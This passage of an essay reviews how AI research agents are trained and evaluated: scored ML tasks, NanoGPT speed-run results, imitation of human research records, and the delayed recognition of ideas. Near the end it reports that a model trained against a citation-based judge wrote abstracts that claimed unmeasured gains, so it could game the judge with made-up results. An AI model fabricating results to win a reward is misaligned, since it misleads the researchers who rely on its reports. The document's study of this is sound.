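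To verify each task, a GPT-5 agent tries to complete it. If the code crashes, GPT-5 either repairs it using the error messages or writes it again, and the pipeline drops the task after a set number of failures. About 500 tasks passed. This check catches broken code, but a task can run without crashing and still have a score that measures the wrong thing.

Cai and Behl aimed to collect 256 attempts by GPT-5 at each task. They kept about 34,000 attempts that included at least one valid submission and were not too long, and trained two small models to imitate them. The models' overall scores on MLGym rose by 9% and 12%. Because the training used imitation rather than RL, the experiment does not test whether the generated scores work as rewards. The new tasks share MLGym's tools and submission rules, and Cai and Behl could not tell how much of the gain came from familiarity with the format. The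 pipeline also drops any task that GPT-5 cannot complete, so the training data leaves out the hardest problems.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the delay in RL on such tasks to the size of the datasets. The paper's system, SandMLE, starts from 60 Kaggle competitions that average about 4 million examples each and produces miniature tasks with 50 to 200 examples. The average run takes 14 seconds instead of 196.

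SandMLE builds each task from scratch, using language models in four roles. Deleting most of an existing competition's data would also make it fast, but the human entrants' scores would no longer be a fair standard. In one of the original competitions, entrants identify animals in wildlife photographs. The "data strategist" keeps the problem's structure, with 23 classes of very unequal size, but changes the subject to road damage photographed from a moving vehicle. It also defines a hidden rule that determines each image's correct label. The "ML developer" writes a program that draws 147 road images with cracks, potholes and motion blur, labels them by the rule, and runs several simple methods to set the medal thresholds. The "MLOps engineer" writes the scoring program, and the "technical writer" writes the instructions. Of 1,200 planned tasks, 912 passed the automatic checks, and Zhou and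 colleagues trained on 848 of them.

They also gave partial credit for reaching milestones:

$$r = 0.1f + 0.3v + 0.1m + 0.2b + 0.2s + 0.1g$$

Here $f$ is the share of steps in the required format, and $v$ is 1 if the submission is valid. Each of the other terms is 1 if the score passes the corresponding threshold (median, bronze, silver or gold). A correctly formatted attempt that passes only the median threshold earns 0.5, and one that reaches silver earns 0.9. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained other agents with a sparse reward of 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold.

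*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) includes a calculation that shows why sparse rewards are a problem. If an agent makes eight attempts at a task, each with a 5% chance of success, all eight get the same pass-or-fail reward 66% of the time. When that happens, the agent learns nothing from the task. Zhou and colleagues used only four attempts per task, which makes identical rewards even more likely.

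With a 30-billion-parameter model, the agent trained with milestone rewards won medals in six of the 22 test competitions (27.3%). The agent trained with the sparse reward won three (13.6%), the same number as the untrained model. A difference of three medals could easily be luck, though agents trained with milestone rewards also won more medals at the two smaller model sizes, with five against three at one size and five against four at the other.

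The test competitions used real, full-size datasets, so practice on miniature tasks seems to have helped with larger ones. The benefit depended on the scaffold, the software that organises an agent's steps. With the AIRA scaffold, training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's total from four medals to six, but with AIDE it stayed at three. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues found a similar benefit on new tasks. Their 9-billion-parameter agent's average percentile on DSBench, a separate set of Kaggle problems, rose from 23.9 to 32.8 after training, slightly above that of a 120-billion-parameter model without this training.

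Miniature tasks could still teach an agent to avoid methods that need a lot of data, because those methods would do badly in every episode with 150 examples. Small models introduce the same bias.

### Rewarding ideas by running them

Competitions mostly reward the competent use of known methods. Si and colleagues instead rewarded ideas based on the results of automated experiments. Besides the pre-training task described earlier, they used a post-training task in which ideas had to improve the RL algorithm used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With the standard algorithm, the model reached 48.0% accuracy.

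RL raised the average accuracy that ideas achieved on the post-training task from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best result in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend, as it had on the pre-training task.

The rise in average reward may be weak evidence that the ideas improved, because an idea whose code failed scored zero. On the pre-training task, the baseline recipe earns a reward of about 0.307. If every idea that ran had matched the baseline, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would account for the whole rise. The model's reasoning also became shorter during training. Si and colleagues found that code failed more often for ideas with longer reasoning, so the reward probably favoured ideas that were simple to implement.

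Their records of frontier models' ideas suggest another reason why the average and best results can diverge. On the pre-training task, GPT-5's ideas for tuning existing settings had an average loss of 3.254, while its new algorithms averaged a much worse 3.894. But its best new algorithm reached 3.170, better than the 3.195 from its best tuning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also got better average results from tuning, but their best new algorithms matched or beat their best tuning. This comparison somewhat favours new algorithms, because they made up most of the ideas and so had more chances at the best result. Even so, a reward for the average result would favour tuning in all three models.

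Evolutionary search did better at finding exceptional ideas. In each of ten rounds, a frontier model received earlier ideas with their scores, then wrote variants of the successful ones and some new ideas. The best post-training recipe reached 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The best pre-training recipe cut the time to the target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. In a test with GPT-5, search also beat generating the same number of ideas independently. Only Opus 4.5 kept improving over many rounds, while the other two models levelled off early.

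The RL run used a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, so this does not establish that search is better than RL in general. Search produces a better recipe for one problem but leaves the model unchanged, so the model starts the next problem with no more research skill.

### What agents achieve on the NanoGPT speed-run

Si and colleagues adapted their pre-training task from the NanoGPT speed-run, which has a public record of every human improvement since May 2024. The best time to train the speed-run's 124-million-parameter model has fallen from 45 minutes to less than two.

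In April, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, classified 77 of these records by originality. The most important idea was the Muon optimizer, which began in the speed-run. But shallow and moderate changes, such as switching to a faster software library, produced a 21-fold speed-up, which deeper ideas multiplied by only about 1.5.

Four records credited an AI agent alongside a human. *Aster* (2026) describes one, in which an agent cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by improving how kernels use memory. Another agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow to moderate, but noted that many recent human records were similar. Four examples are too few to show that agents are less original than people.

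A more controlled test followed in July, when METR (2026) ran six models for up to five days, with a budget of up to $10,000 each for GPUs and model use. The models started from a training recipe that took 85.56 seconds. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

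METR compared these gains with the cost of human work. It used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model to calculate that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. It then calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same speed-up. Above that budget, paying a person gives better results. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% gain by a person costs $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

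GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different values of a few settings. The speed-run's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help less with other models, though he would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. His favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring how long each training step took. He rejected a change that stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, because it was too specific to that target.

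Newer models have done much better on a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 runs of this contest with 18 models. The baseline needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the two, while GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. Both models' results come from their best runs, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours.

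The contest also had an easier starting point than METR's. People had already found a way to cut Prime Intellect's baseline by 21%, whereas METR's agents started from a recipe that people had refined for nearly two years. The agents had no internet access, but they could still use published methods from their training data. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 recipe, METR saw Claude Opus 4.7 apply later speed-run improvements from memory.

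None of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the best models stood out for how they tested them. They repeated borderline experiments, returned to failed ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed additions that no longer helped. Fable 5 also found pairs of changes that helped together even though each was harmful alone. Weaker models rejected ideas after one unlucky seed or mistook their own bugs for evidence against a method.

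### Does the skill carry over to research without a score?

Companies also want agents for research that has no ready-made score. Training on scored projects might help with this because both kinds of project need many of the same skills. A researcher who studies why a model is poor at Zulu has to debug code, plan a series of experiments and decide whether a small difference is real, much like an entrant in a speed-run. The habits that distinguished Prime Intellect's best models would be useful in almost any experimental project.

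Mehta and colleagues found direct evidence of transfer between coding tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of requested features that worked, but it fell to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects take an agent hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one before training, although no training task was nearly as long.

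Mehta and colleagues compared attempts by the original and trained models at the same tasks. The original model often wrote most of a feature but missed a requirement, or tested only the cases its code already handled. On tasks that only the trained model solved, it covered the whole specification and based its tests on the requirements. The group concluded that training had taught "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of a subject. In the group's earlier work, training on office tasks that involved no programming raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, from 20.5% to 26.3%.

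However, all these benchmarks are scored automatically, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which made the training tasks. A habit of finishing specified work should help an agent carry out a research plan, but it may do little to help it choose one, because a research project rarely comes with a list of requirements.

The case against transfer is that scored tasks teach agents to tune rather than invent. Si and colleagues saw this during RL, when their model settled on two easy changes. The evidence from the speed-run is weaker, because METR and Prime Intellect tested finished models and do not know what training produced their habits. Tian and Yang trained on the speed-run with their reward-rate method, but METR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on it.

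The choice of tasks may add to the problem. METR looks for tasks with a clear measure, steady progress and easy verification, and warns that these simplifications could make agents appear more useful than they are. The same features make tasks convenient for training, but an agent trained only on such tasks would see many small, regular gains and few projects in which months of failure lead to a breakthrough.

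Experience can also make research faster without making its results better. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five frontier agents series of related machine learning tasks, usually with 30 minutes per task. They ran each agent both with and without its files and conversation from earlier tasks. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with experience led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the end the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with experience. The experiment tested memory rather than training, and the tasks were short, so it is only indirect evidence about RL.

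Tuning matters in research, since most of the human speed-up on NanoGPT came from fairly simple changes. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the contest or the models caused the lack of new methods. METR found that 33% of the human records after the first 20 relied on ideas invented in the speed-run, which suggests that the contest leaves room for invention.

### An experiment to settle the question

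A direct test would compare three copies of one model. Researchers would train the first on scored machine learning tasks and the second on ordinary coding tasks, using the same amount of compute, and leave the third unchanged. All three would then work on open research problems with no score, such as explaining why a small model makes errors in Zulu. Each copy would choose its own measures and experiments and draw its own conclusions. A separate coding agent would implement the experiments for all three, so that better programming could not explain a difference in their results.

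Researchers would rerun the decisive experiments. Experts would judge the questions and the conclusions separately, without knowing which copy had done the work. The controls could follow Qin and colleagues' study, in which both versions of an agent had the same tasks, data and time.

If the copy trained on research tasks beat the one trained on coding, it would have learned something from scored research that coding does not teach. If the two did equally well and both beat the untrained copy, the benefit would more likely be a general habit of finishing work, which Mehta and colleagues describe. The research-trained copy might also reach sounder conclusions but ask less interesting questions, and then both sides of the argument would be partly right.

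Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two copies takes 63 projects per copy by the earlier formula, or 189 for all three copies. If each project used 40 H100-hours at $2.50 an hour, the experiments would cost about $19,000. Having two experts spend three hours each on every project, at $150 an hour, would add about $170,000. Reruns and the training itself would cost extra, but a large AI company could easily afford the test.

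## Learning from records of how research was done

Imitation learning could teach an agent to choose its own problems and measures of success, which scored tasks do not. The model trains on records of skilled people at work and learns to predict what the person did next. If a record contains the decisions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ from a project with description $p$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid p, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

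where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the decision the researcher actually made. The method needs no reward and runs no experiments, so slow and noisy experiments do not make it more expensive. Each decision also has its own target, whereas an RL episode has one reward for everything in it. But the method needs a record of the steps, and most researchers publish only the result.

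### What a paper leaves out

*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the histories of published projects from their code. One project, Curvature Tuning, adjusts a trained neural network by replacing its ReLUs (units that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged) with a smoother curve whose shape depends on one number, β. The table compares what a method section would include with the decisions in the code history.

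| Finished method | Decisions that led to it |
|---|---|
| Replace each ReLU with an equal mix of two smooth curves | 6 September 2024: try one smooth curve. 10 September: rewrite it so that it approaches ReLU as β approaches 1. 25 November: mix it with a second curve |
| Make the change after training | 9 September: train small networks with the new curve. 11 September: train with ReLU and swap the curve in afterwards |
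| For a new task, change the units and then fit a new final layer | 17 September: fit the layer first. 25 October: compare both orders and keep the reverse |
| Test on ResNet and Swin networks | January 2025: test five sizes of ResNet, and try an older design called VGG. 4 February: replace VGG with Swin |

A model that studies only the left column can learn what the method is. The right column could also teach the model to try an idea on a toy problem first, or to test the order of two steps instead of assuming it. But the code history doesn't show why the team added a second curve or dropped VGG.

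Papers also omit many practical details. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, checked 23 machine learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements, which may be one reason agents can fail even when given the paper. Much of the work also goes into failed attempts. In 24,008 attempts by AI agents at the RE-Bench tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. *XScientist* (2026) adds that someone who sees only the final success cannot know whether the researchers changed the metric midway or silently dropped a failed baseline.

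### Which records exist

Several projects have collected records of the research process. Gong and colleagues used code histories, while Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TraceML*, used saved versions of Kaggle competition notebooks. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gathered logs of training runs, and *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) looked for laboratory records that could be turned into tests for agents. Peer reviews and authors' replies appear on OpenReview, where Goel and colleagues got the papers they used.

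| Record | Rough scale | Access | Does it give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code histories | 599 usable projects from about 15,000 conference papers | Public | Rarely; it shows what changed |
| Kaggle notebooks | 4,465 histories with 149,483 versions | Public, though some licences forbid redistribution | Rarely; a model has to infer the intent |
| Experiment-tracking logs | 19,650 runs from open projects, plus 4,503 files from Hugging Face | Public for open projects, private in companies | No, mainly settings and scores |
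| Speed-run logs | 1,516 in one archive | Public | Rarely |
| Peer-review exchanges | Thousands of papers a year | Public at some large conferences | Yes, but authors write them afterwards to persuade reviewers |
| Laboratory notebooks | Some of about 375 candidate sources for TwinLab-Bench | A few are open | Often, but with gaps |
| Laboratory chat | Unknown | Almost all private | Often, in fragments |

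Most code histories record too little work to show how the research was done. Of the 15,000 NeurIPS papers from 2022 to 2025 that Gong and colleagues examined, about 5,000 had a matching code repository. Only 677 of those repositories had enough recorded work before publication. Most of the rest had too few saved changes or too short a history. A language model then read each history in order and grouped the changes into research decisions. It found 13,271 decisions in 599 projects, 24% of which the projects' researchers later abandoned or replaced.

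Code and mathematics have far more public material. The Stack v2, an open collection of code, holds roughly 900 billion tokens, and MegaMath, a collection of mathematical text that includes worked solutions, holds roughly 370 billion. At a generous 100 tokens each, the 13,271 decisions come to 1.3 million tokens, so the code collection is almost 700,000 times larger. Developers can also produce more code and mathematics by having models write new solutions and keeping those that pass a check.

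### What models have gained from these records

Gong and colleagues tested whether the order of decisions contains information that finished papers lack. A model read the first one to three decisions of a project and predicted the next one. A judge model gave up to 2 points for naming the right part of the project and up to 2 for naming the right kind of action.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 1.33 out of 4 on 134 projects without help, and 1.62 with written advice that another model had drawn from the histories of 19 other projects. Advice drawn from the finished papers left the score at 1.33, and advice drawn from histories with the decisions shuffled raised it only to 1.35. Almost all of the benefit therefore depended on knowing what the researchers did and in what order.

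Training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 375 decisions from 125 projects also raised its score, from 1.03 to 1.20, and RL with the judge's score as the reward then raised it to 1.51. That is still low, since deliberately wrong decisions from the same area of research averaged 2.39 when the group used them to check the judge.

Yan and colleagues compared people with two AI agents on seven Kaggle competitions. In 9% of the versions where it was possible, strong human competitors returned to an approach they had set aside, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. The agents returned to an earlier approach once in all their runs. A short planning prompt based on human practice raised one agent's scores in some competitions, but it brought only three of the six habits measured closer to the human pattern and moved the other three further away.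 People had weeks and the agents had twelve hours, which may explain part of the difference. Training agents on records of human work might change more habits than the prompt did.

Other collections record agents instead of people. *Scientist World* (2026) holds about 6,400 hours of AI-run research, averaging 25 experiments per attempt. *Camyla* (2026) includes 232,499 recorded events from 62 medical-imaging experiments, 22 of which were unsuccessful. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), small models trained to imitate a larger open model's attempts at 555 generated tasks scored about 3% higher on MLGym. Agent records are easy to produce in bulk, but a model trained on them learns another model's research taste rather than an experienced researcher's.

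### Records that researchers now create as they work

Researchers who work through an AI agent leave a detailed record with no extra effort. Liu and colleagues point out that these researchers' instructions, failed experiments and changes of plan already exist as text, and that every suggestion they reject is evidence of what they consider good research. Liu and colleagues built a tool that reads each session when it ends, files the decisions and dead ends, and labels whether the person or the AI proposed each step. Without those labels, a model trained on the records could learn to imitate its own suggestions.

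*ScienceBuddy* (Xue, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn such sessions into RL tasks. The system, released in September 2026, is a workspace where biomedical researchers analyse data and search the literature with an agent. It groups the messages about one objective and writes a self-contained task that includes the researcher's final requirements but not the agent's earlier answer. It then derives a rubric from the whole conversation and weights the criteria by importance.

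For example, one researcher asked an agent to study the gene JAK1 and the results of immunotherapy in lung cancer, then told it to examine JAK1 itself before its interactions. The corresponding rubric would require a plan to focus on the gene and to test its link with patients' outcomes before investigating mechanisms. The researcher's correction becomes a criterion that can be used to score thousands of future attempts. Xue and colleagues do not treat a researcher's approval as proof that an answer is right.

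Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 42.2% to 73.3% after three cycles of revising the agent's instructions and training its model. But those questions came from existing biology benchmarks, and the JAK1 rubric is only an illustration. In a separate experiment on the instructions alone, a language model took the researcher's role. The improvement is evidence that the training loop works, but it doesn't yet show that researchers' corrections teach an agent to plan better research.

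Companies can also pay experts to record their work and explain each decision aloud, which captures the reasons that code histories lack. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour project would cost $6,000, and 1,000 such projects would cost $6 million, excluding computing costs. A six-month project would cost about $156,000 in wages. Paid demonstrations are therefore likely to favour short projects, in which researchers seldom have to decide whether to give up on a direction after months of work.

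A company with many researchers has an advantage because its staff produce long records as part of their normal work. If 500 researchers each ran four agent sessions a day, the company would collect about 500,000 sessions a year. It would also have the results of its failed experiments, which outsiders rarely see. In one pre-training setting that Wang and colleagues tested, giving a model past results raised the correlation between its predicted ranking of experiments and the true ranking from 0.609 to 0.892, while much longer reasoning raised it only to 0.648.

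### Whether imitation limits a model to human skill

Imitation rewards a model for doing what the researcher did, including the mistakes. Developers can raise the limit this puts on the model's performance by keeping only the best work of many people, but the training objective still does not favour a decision that none of them would have made.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that records of earlier attempts can hold a good model back. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to improve on existing solutions to five RE-Bench tasks. Both received a paper-style description of the solution, and one also received records of what earlier agents had tried. The copy with the records still made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. On one task, it found a good approach after 9 minutes, while the other took six and a half hours.

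The copy with the records finished ahead on only three tasks. On a task about speeding up a GPU calculation, the copy without the records tried compressing the inputs to 8-bit numbers, which the records never mentioned, and won. The copy with the records kept to the design they recommended. When the researchers repeated the two lost tasks with an older, weaker model, the records helped on both. The evidence is indirect because the models read the records instead of training on them, but it fits the idea that demonstrations help most when the learner is weaker than the demonstrator.

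The usual reply is that imitation only has to give RL a starting point. A model learns nothing from pass-or-fail rewards until some of its attempts succeed. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If imitation raises the success rate to 5%, 56% do. *LiteResearcher* (2026) reports that imitation gave RL a strong start for agents that search for information, but left substantial room for improvement.

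Gong and colleagues' results look similar, since RL added more than imitation did. But their reward measured resemblance to the human decision, so it would have penalized an idea better than the researcher's. To surpass the researchers it learns from, an agent needs rewards based on actual results, which brings back the delays and costs of running experiments. Starting with imitation reduces the number of experiments the agent needs, but each one still takes as long to run.

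### Missing alternatives and missing reasons

A record also shows only what followed from the researcher's decision, not what would have followed from another one. If a team dropped a good idea after one unlucky run, a model trained to imitate the team learns to do the same. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) therefore argues that training data should include abandoned branches and failed replications, and warns that notebooks, code histories and reviews often omit the alternatives or contain justifications written after the fact.

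Repeated attempts at the same problem provide some of the missing comparisons. Scientist World stores several independent solutions to each of its problems along with their measured improvements, so a model can compare different choices. A company could also test the options its researchers rejected. Wang and colleagues' experiments on a small language model took an average of 18 H100-hours each. At that rate, testing one alternative to each of the 13,271 decisions would cost about $600,000. A company could afford this for small experiments, but not for decisions about large training runs.

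Missing reasons may be easier to supply, because a language model can write plausible ones. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this on 1.8 million papers in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*. A model added an overall plan for each paper and a passage of deliberation before each section, and left the paper's own text unchanged. The additions roughly doubled the original 30 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the result averaged up to 54.3 on writing tests, compared with 52.1 for one trained on the plain papers. On general reasoning tests, it scored between 45.7 and 46.8, compared with 46.3 for a model that skipped this training stage.

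The small effect on reasoning is unsurprising because the generated passages explain how to write up a finding, not how to reach it. Other projects target the research process more directly. *GIANTS* (2026) trains a model to predict a paper's main insight from summaries of two earlier papers. In one version, a stronger model that is given the insight supplies the reasoning. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) reconstructs 1,170 paths from reading the literature to choosing an idea or writing a proposal, and uses a second model to check that the hidden answer does not leak into the earlier steps.

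Such a check can remove obvious hints, but the writer still has information about which path succeeded. The writer can invent a believable reason for dropping VGG from the Curvature Tuning project, but it cannot recover the result of an unpublished failed experiment, which only the people who ran it or the company that kept their logs can supply.

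## Ideas whose value is recognised years later

Even a complete record of a project can end before anyone knows whether its idea was good. Researchers had most of the methods behind deep neural networks by the late 1980s, but the field did not widely accept the approach until around 2012. A training procedure that rewarded ideas for their eventual influence could not have rewarded this one until about 25 years later.

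### Credit over decades

A reward that arrives years later depends on many decisions besides the agent's. If a research agent proposes a new network design, whether people use it ten years later depends on who reads about it, who writes fast code for it, which chips companies build and which rival designs appear. By then, newer models will have replaced the one that proposed the design. Its developer could use the outcome to train a successor, but the successor would be learning from another model's decision, much as it would from a record of human research.

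RL usually handles delay by discounting. Training then maximizes

$$G = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps after the decision and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. If a step is a month and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward ten years away counts for 30% of its value, and one thirty years away for less than 3%. The agent therefore learns to prefer ideas that pay off soon. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the distant reward its full weight, but also gives full weight to every chance event that affected it.

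Those events make the variance grow with the delay. Suppose the final outcome is the idea's own effect, $\delta$, plus the effects of $m$ later decisions by other people, which are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ each. The outcome then has a variance of $m\sigma^2$. By the sample-size formula in the section on noise, detecting the idea's effect takes

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\, m\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

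histories with the idea and as many without it. If the idea matters as much as one typical later decision, and there are 1,000 of those, $n$ is 15,700. Only one history ever happens. A training procedure can pool the outcomes of many different ideas instead, but each outcome is just as noisy, and few ideas are old enough to have one.

### What the delays waited for

The value of backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each parameter of a neural network to reduce its error, became clear only once suitable hardware was available. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. Researchers designed a deep convolutional network, a type suited to images, in 1982, and combined the two ideas in 1989. But results on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, improved sharply only in 2011 and 2012.

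Training a deep network consists largely of multiplying matrices. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s did this badly because they worked through instructions one at a time and repeatedly fetched numbers from memory. GPUs, developed for graphics, could do many multiplications in parallel. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Software also held neural networks back, since the languages that most AI researchers used until the mid-1990s suited logical rules much better.

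Other ideas proved valuable only once a complementary idea or a need for them emerged. Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise step by step, appeared in 2015. They became competitive in 2020, when researchers combined them with a simpler training objective and a better network. By 2022, popular image generators used them. Mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small network chooses which parts of a larger one to use, date from 1991. They became important for language models after 2017, once models were so large that using every parameter for every token wasted computation.

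Some papers wait mainly for the right readers. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for "sleeping beauties", papers that gather few citations for years and then suddenly many, among 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication, $c_0$, to its peak in year $t_m$. They then added up how far its yearly citations $c_t$ fell below that line, $\ell_t$:

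$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 a year over ten years has a $B$ of 0. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next has a $B$ of 90, which puts it in the top 1%. Ke and colleagues found no clear gap in delay between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. About 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

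One example is a 1977 paper by the anthropologist Wayne Zachary about friendships in a karate club. It went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until physicists used its data to test a method for finding communities in networks.

However, an idea can be in use long before its original paper is widely cited. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with fewer numbers, did not rise sharply until 2002, decades after statisticians had begun using the method.

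### Was the early reward wrong?

An agent rewarded for experimental results in 1989 would have learned to avoid deep networks, which would often have been the right choice with the computers available. The reward would have measured how well deep networks suited the tools of the time. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if an alternative is better.

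Available hardware still influences which research ideas succeed, an effect Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on GPUs, so their weak uptake is poor evidence of how good the idea is. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about language models that generate text by diffusion, because chip designers are optimising for the Transformer. But Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

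Some people foresaw what hardware neural networks would need decades before results could confirm it. Hooker cites essays from the early 1980s which argued, partly from biology and from an understanding of how the networks worked, that they would require massively parallel machines. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends deliberately planning ahead in this way, by developing algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available. A research agent could do the same, but it would have no incentive to if its reward were measured on today's GPUs.

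### Ideas that catch on within months

Many important ideas are recognised quickly. The Transformer appeared in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI had built its first GPT model on it. Moonshot adopted a variant of the Muon optimizer within about a year of its first appearance in the NanoGPT speed-run. IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators, appeared in August 2023 and had 1,397 citations in a dataset that Jiang (2026) compiled for *HindSight*, a test of research ideas.

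Most papers get their citations early or not at all. Ke and colleagues found that the vast majority reach a single citation peak soon after publication. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a medical paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. A reward that treated few or no citations after five years as failure would therefore rarely be wrong, at least by that paper's definition of a sleeping beauty. The rare mistakes could still matter, because one might reject an idea as important as backpropagation.

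Ideas whose value is recognised quickly probably matter more for AI progress over the next few years than those recognised late. The two largest efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, were both widely adopted within a few years. An agent could learn to find ideas of this kind from existing experiments, although the problems of noise and scale would still apply.

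Delayed recognition is a better reason to doubt that such an agent would find a successor to the Transformer if that successor needs hardware nobody has built. Even then, AI could shorten some delays. A model trained on papers from many disciplines may connect a neglected result with a field where it would be useful, and agents can retest old ideas whenever hardware improves.

### Learning from outcomes that are already known

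Old papers already have outcomes, so a model can learn from them without waiting. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and formed 720,341 pairs, each matching two papers from the same field and period. One paper in each pair led the other by at least 8 citations and at least 30%. A model read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasoned about them and received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited one.

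On 1,000 new pairs of papers, training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. A choice counted as correct only if the model made it again with the papers in the opposite order. Accuracy also rose on papers from 2025, from 71.7% to 83.1%. Training still added at least 8 points when both papers came from the same author, so the improvement did not depend only on famous names.

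Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. For each of 4,000 recent papers, the model wrote eight follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with the other seven, and the reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When an untrained judge provided the reward, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement did not require the citation data.

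Nobody tested the ideas in experiments, but the model had to write each one as the title and abstract of a finished paper. One example abstract describes gains in mathematics and coding that nobody had measured. The judge learned from real abstracts, in which strong results are often a good sign, so the model can exploit the judge by making up stronger results.

*TastyBench* withheld results from the models and found much less skill. It ranked 38 papers on RL for language models by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. Models read a short description of each method and chose between pairs of papers, and the benchmark compared the resulting ranking with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. Even with the papers' full introductions and methods, which often hint at the results, Gemini's ranking had a correlation of only 0.525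 with the citation ranking.

The two studies differ in other ways that could explain part of the gap. Tong and colleagues' main test used pairs of papers whose citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half, while the 38 papers in *TastyBench* covered one narrow topic and all had at least 20 citations. The *TastyBench* models also had no special training. No human researchers took the *TastyBench* test, so the task may simply be very hard.

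Jiang's *HindSight* tests a model's own ideas. A model from Meta wrote 100 ideas with the help of papers published before June 2023 and 100 without them. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches. Each idea gets the score of its best match, based 60% on citations and 40% on acceptance at a leading conference. An idea without a match scores zero.

Ideas written with access to earlier papers matched a later paper 81% of the time and scored 0.297 on average, compared with 42% and 0.119 for those written without it. A language-model judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with access, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that merely sound new, but a truly new idea would also be less likely to resemble a paper published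 within 30 months.

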